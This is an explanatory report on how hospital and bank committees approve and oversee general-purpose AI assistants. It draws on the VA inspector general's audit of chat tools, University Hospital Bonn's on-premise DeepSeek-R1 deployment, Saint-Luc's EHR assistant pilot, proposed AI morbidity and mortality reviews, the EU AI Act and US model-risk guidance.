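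Hospitals could test, with little extra work, who best predicts an AI system's performance. Before a silent run of a sepsis alert, a committee could ask data scientists, ward staff and a mixed group to predict independently how many alerts the model will raise each day and what share will be correct. The silent run will produce the true figures anyway. One run would show very little, but a network of hospitals that did this for every new alert would eventually learn whose forecasts to trust, and whether the mixed groups did better than an average of the other two groups' forecasts.

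## Case reports and audits of approving general-purpose AI

Staff choose what to ask a general-purpose assistant, often after the committee has voted. The committee therefore has to decide what its approval covers before it can say what evidence would support that approval.

### What the approval covers

Suppose a hospital wants to give its staff an assistant built on a large language model. Staff have proposed ten tasks, including summarising records, drafting discharge letters, translating leaflets and checking doses. Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and receptionists would use it, and the hospital expects three versions of the model over the year. That makes 10 × 4 × 3 = 120 combinations of task, user group and version.

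The user group matters because people differ in which errors they notice. A pharmacist will probably spot a wrong dose in a draft letter, while a receptionist probably won't. The version matters because an update can remove a fault or introduce one.

A committee that met for about 18 hours a year, as Michigan Medicine's does, would have nine minutes for each of the 120 combinations, even if it did nothing else. Testing would take much longer. If clinicians grade 150 answers and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. Grading 150 answers for every combination means grading 18,000 in total, which takes 1,500 hours at five minutes each.

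The hospital could reduce this total. Receptionists don't need to check doses, and testers can reuse the same cases when a new version arrives. But the list will still leave out whatever staff think of later.

The committee could instead approve the assistant for everyone or sort its uses into a few risk classes. The table assumes three classes and a fresh review of each new version.

| What the committee approves | Reviews in a year | What could go wrong |
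|---|---:|---|
| The assistant, for any use | 3 | Good results on safe tasks win approval for dangerous ones |
| Each combination of task and user group | 120 | Staff get tired of waiting and use a chatbot on their own phones |
| Three classes of use | 9 | The committee puts a use in the wrong class |

The committee could set rules for each class of use. For example, it could let all staff use the system to reword text that they can check at a glance, let clinicians use it, after a local test, to draft from a patient's record, and forbid using it to advise on treatment until there is better evidence.

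Classes of use seem the most workable of these options, but conversations do not stay within one class. A doctor may ask for a summary of a patient's record and then ask what to prescribe. The committee needs a technical member to say whether the software can block the second request, and a ward doctor to say how often people will make it.

### How drugs and organisms compare

Other committees already approve things with many uses. Doctors can prescribe a drug for conditions not on its label, so a formulary committee can give it a restricted listing. Biosafety committees approve procedures as well as organisms, because a bacterium that is safe in a sealed flask may be dangerous in a procedure that sprays fine droplets. NIH's draft policy sorts experiments into classes, some of which a single reviewer could approve.

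A drug is easier to approve than a language model in two respects. Its maker has tested it for at least one stated use, and its chemistry limits its other uses. It also stays the same after the committee lists it, so evidence about it accumulates, whereas each update to a language model makes earlier evidence less useful.

Under the draft biosafety policy, approvals for experiments on organisms would expire, and researchers would need approval before making changes that affect the risk. This works when researchers make the changes, but the supplier usually makes the changes to a hosted AI system, and the hospital may not know about them.

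### Models that change after approval

Suppliers can update models much more often than committees usually meet. According to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). A committee that meets monthly would have met once or twice in that time. At the same pace, Google would release about 15 models during a six-month trial of one model.

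Few hospitals would want to adopt every release, and a contract can fix the version for a time. The committee then has a stable product to test, but hospital staff go without newer models that may do the job much better, as one did for Hyperscribe.

A hospital could keep a set of local test cases, run every proposed version on them, and do a full review only if the results get worse or the product gains a new ability. Someone with technical understanding has to decide what counts as a new ability. For example, a tool that starts searching the web may run on the same model as before but draw on different information.

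### The Veterans Affairs chat tools

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave its staff two general-purpose AI assistants: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both were available for work involving patient information. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an independent auditor, examined their clinical use between October 2025 and February 2026.

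According to VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an early warning published in January, the department's work on AI in health care was driven by an informal collaboration between two small offices, the chief AI officer's team and an AI institute with three staff. Neither office coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety when they made the chat tools available for clinical use. The centre's lead on AI recalled only one meeting about AI with the institute's parent office, and some unsuccessful attempts to make contact.

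VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the full audit published in June, describes an application that two employees built so colleagues could share prompts, the instructions that users give an assistant. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising and six for other purposes. People who share prompts are probably keener than most, so these proportions may not be typical, and the department had no way to measure clinical use more widely. It offered training and tips but did not evaluate the prompts or the answers they produced.

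The wording of a prompt affects how many mistakes the model makes. VA OIG cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.5% of AI output in clinical documentation was false or invented, and 44% of those errors were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care if nobody corrected them. The model also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. A Belgian hospital team cites the same study as evidence that AI's error rates can approach or fall below those of human experts. But the rates come from that study's prompts, and nobody had measured them for the prompts that VA staff were sharing.

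VA treated a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, very differently. The scribe, which VA was piloting, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. VA classed it as high-impact, so it needed testing before use, monitoring and human oversight. A doctor could get much the same service without any of these safeguards by pasting the transcript of a consultation into VA GPT and asking for a note.

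The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed each user's responsibility. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. One leader also said federal policy was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This has some merit because the treating doctor knows the patient and can check a summary against the record, but each doctor sees only a few of the tool's mistakes and cannot tell whether colleagues are finding the same ones.

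The auditors searched the department's system for reporting patient-safety incidents, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is not very reassuring, because the system had no category for AI and nobody could identify afterwards which records a chat tool had helped to write. A safety manager might correctly record a missed allergy without learning that a chat tool had left it out of a summary. The audit found serious gaps in oversight, but it does not show how many patients, if any, were harmed.

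The auditors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They did not consider this use high-impact because they checked the output against the originals and did not base decisions mainly on it. They were probably right, which is a good argument for classifying uses instead of products.

### The department's reply

VA OIG recommended that the department define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to those tools, and include AI in its patient-safety programmes. The department's head of health care agreed "in principle" to the first recommendation and agreed to the other two, with a target date of April 2027 for all three.

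The department plans to set requirements for particular applications, including tests before use, monitoring, training for each use and penalties for misuse. It will also update its list of tools as they gain new capabilities. Neither chat tool could search the web during the review, so their knowledge was out of date, but the department later reported that Copilot Chat had gained this ability. Web search may correct old information, but it may also bring in unreliable pages, and tests from before the change would not reliably predict either effect.

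The two offices that supplied the tools will jointly lead the group writing the guidance. They know the technology best, but they have an interest in its success. The patient-safety centre now has a representative on a related subcommittee that will help with the guidance, which adds some of the missing expertise. If staff keep using the tools until April 2027, they will have used them without the new rules for ten months after the full audit.

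### When federal rules require testing

The department and its auditors relied on the same policy, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its users and provide human oversight. Agencies must also consult users and the public, and give people affected by the AI a way to appeal.

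Federal policy treats AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The White House memorandum presumes that health-care AI is high-impact if it affects diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Tests of high-impact AI must simulate the results that the agency expects in real use, so a supplier's benchmark score would be a weak substitute for them.

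The definition is fairly easy to apply to a sepsis alert, which has one output and prompts one kind of decision, but harder to apply to a summary. A summary is a convenience if the doctor also reads the full record, but it may be the main basis for treatment if the doctor is busy and reads nothing else. The same software could therefore be high-impact on one ward and not on another. An agency can't tell which from the product's description, so it needs someone who knows how much time doctors have.

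If an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, most of these requirements do not apply. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must track and publish any waivers they grant for high-impact systems that do not comply. VA did not need a waiver for its chat tools because it had not classified them as high-impact. Classification is therefore the decision that most needs both technical and domain expertise, but VA's patient-safety experts had no part in making the tools available.

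### Five approvals in Bonn

University Hospital Bonn was much more careful about one kind of risk, the exposure of patients' data. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how radiologists and the hospital's research IT department set up DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download, on the hospital's own server so that patients' data would not leave the building. Five bodies had to agree before the model could be used clinically.

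| Body | What it required or provided |
|---|---|
| Board of directors | Funding and formal permission to run the service |
| Data protection officer | An assessment of data flows and safeguards, and deletion of chats within 30 days |
| Information security officer | A live audit and a document on the software's design and security |
| Works council, which represents staff | Voluntary use, and no usage statistics for monitoring employees |
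| Compliance department | Human oversight, openness about AI use, and a training course before anyone could log in |

These requirements are sensible, and the system passed all its automated security tests. But none of the requirements called for evidence that the model's answers were good enough for radiology. Radiologists judged the quality of the answers in a one-week pilot in July 2025, which a research review board had approved as a study.

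In the pilot, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, could use ten ready-made prompts in their daily work. They rated the prompts and reported any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. Nobody reported a critical error in six of the tasks, which included translating reports and simplifying them for patients. Three of the 16 radiologists who asked the model to write a conclusion from a scan's findings reported at least one critical error, as did two of the 18 who used it to correct or improve reports, one of the nine who used it for diagnostic codes, and one of the five who used it to structure CT reports.

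These figures count people who noticed errors, so they do not give an error rate: a trainee who overlooked an omission would have reported nothing. The differences between tasks are still useful to a committee that wants to approve uses by class. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks existing text than when it produces something new.

That rule has exceptions. Recommendations based on radiology guidelines scored well and had no reported critical errors, even though they give advice that was not in the original report. Two users found serious mistakes in report correction, although the task sounds safe. A committee that sorted tasks by how risky they sounded would probably have misclassified both. Radiologists saw great potential in the diagnostic codes but saved little time, because checking the model's codes took about as long as looking them up.

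The model is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees. The pilot provides reasonable evidence for the ten radiology tasks, but little evidence of how well a psychiatrist or a ward nurse would fare using the model for their own tasks. The security approvals apply more widely, since the same safeguards protect everyone's data. Radiologists and IT specialists worked together to build the system, not to approve it. The bodies that could refuse it mostly asked about data, staff rights and the law.

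The hospital has one advantage over VA, because nobody outside can change its model. It can also replace the model without redesigning the security around it. But the approving bodies could then let a new model run under the old one's permission, even though the evidence from the pilot applies only to DeepSeek-R1. Rerunning the ten tasks on the new model would be an easy precaution.

### From a pilot to a whole hospital in Brussels

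Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, involved doctors earlier. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that the team held workshops to introduce doctors to language models and ask what they wanted. Most requests were for easier access to information about patients, research and hospital procedures. The team therefore built a general assistant inside the electronic record.

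The workshops gave the project some contextual knowledge before the design was settled. Doctors also suggested which parts of the medical literature the assistant should search. The design still relies on assumptions that need checking with people who know the records. For example, the assistant has access to only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports shared by other hospitals and clinics. The team also assumed that a discharge letter contains everything a doctor needs to know about a patient's history.

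This could cause a fault that takes both technical and clinical knowledge to find. An engineer knows about the limit of ten documents, and a specialist who follows patients for decades may know that the most important letter is often an old one. Testing on patients with short histories would not reveal the fault.

In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors from nine specialties had 482 conversations with the assistant, and 64% of them used it daily. The hospital then offered it to everyone, and 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations over five months. That is about three conversations per user each month, compared with 17 in the pilot. Late joiners will have lowered this average, but the pilot doctors were evidently much keener than the typical user. A committee should not expect the rest of the hospital to use an assistant as often as the volunteers did.

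Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time savings or effects on patients, because they wanted to know whether the system would work and whether doctors would use it. That is reasonable for a pilot with 28 doctors, but less so for a service with more than 1,000 users, since people can like a tool that does not help them, as the developers in METR's first experiment did.

Users also sent less feedback once the assistant became routine. This decline does not show that there were fewer problems, and Griot and colleagues recommend adding automated monitoring. Monitoring can count failed searches or unusually long answers, but it will not detect a missing letter unless someone has specified which letters matter.

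### Reviewing individual failures

A committee can't foresee every use of a general-purpose AI system, but it can learn from the uses that go wrong. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct a bad outcome without assigning blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose the same for clinical AI in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. Staff would record the request, the AI's answer, what a safe answer would have been and what happened next. Investigators would add technical details such as the model's version, and a group with clinical, technical and safety expertise would decide what to change.

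One example concerns methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can be very dangerous if they take it daily. The patient's record was incomplete, and the AI accepted a daily dose given on a pill bottle from elsewhere. The proposed remedies include an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of risky repeat prescriptions. A software engineer could build the check, but a pharmacist would first need to explain that it was necessary.

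Two reviewers applied the scheme to five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that the scheme works, because the cases were illustrations and both reviewers had helped write the framework.

The proposal also shows a drawback of some approval conditions. Bonn deletes chats within 30 days, which protects patients' privacy. But if a harmful mistake is discovered after two months, nobody can check the doctor's question or the model's output. A data protection officer who sets such a limit alone may not know how long clinical errors take to surface, and a patient-safety officer could tell them. The hospital might then keep chats linked to reported incidents for longer.

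### What European deployers must do

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it, from the deployer, which uses it. Bonn's compliance department concluded that the hospital was a deployer. Under the Act as passed in 2024, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The provider has most of the duty to test the system before use.

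An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These provisions therefore do little to make European hospitals that approve an assistant today test it on their own cases.

Under the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's heavier duties if it gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes the system high-risk. The Act lists triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, as a high-risk use, so a hospital that told its nurses to use a chat assistant for triage could become a provider. It is less clear whether the hospital would become one if the nurses started doing this on their own. A hospital that approves the assistant "for general use" may find it hard to argue that it had excluded triage,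 so it has a legal reason to write down the uses it does not allow.

### Bank rules and independent validation

US banks have had official guidance on checking their models since 2011, and it is more explicit than most hospital rules about who should do the checking. Regulators replaced it in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally takes place before a model's first use. If an urgent need prevents early validation, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also treats use beyond the original purpose as a source of risk that may need further analysis, and applies the same principles to models from outside suppliers.

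The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective, and the standing in the organisation to get changes made. At VA, the patient-safety lead had relevant expertise and independence but could not even arrange a joint working group.

A validator with the skill and authority for effective challenge may still lack contextual knowledge if they have never worked in a branch. The guidance addresses this mainly during development, when a model's future users can explain the business and question surprising results. A bank that buys a finished product misses this input unless it involves its users in validation.

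The revised guidance does not cover generative AI, or agentic AI, which can take actions as well as produce text. The Federal Reserve explains that both are new and changing rapidly. Even without this exclusion, a chat assistant would fit poorly within the guidance's definition of a model as a method for turning data into quantitative estimates. The guidance is also unenforceable, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the parallel notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

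The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. The title reflects a recent executive order and refers to AI in general. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had already received in September their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI.

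The OCC framework comes close to approving classes of use by risk. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after an important change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It could consider how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much the system does without a person's approval. The bank may also record what the system is not designed to do, who may use it and which data it may reach. All of this is optional, since the framework sets no requirements for banks.

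OCC (2026) suggests basing the risk class on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Technical reviewers working alone could easily rank the sophisticated model as riskier, because it is harder to understand and has more ways to fail. A committee can also use this approach to decide whether an update needs a new review. If a bank's drafting assistant gains the ability to send payments, the bank should review it again, even if the underlying model has not changed.
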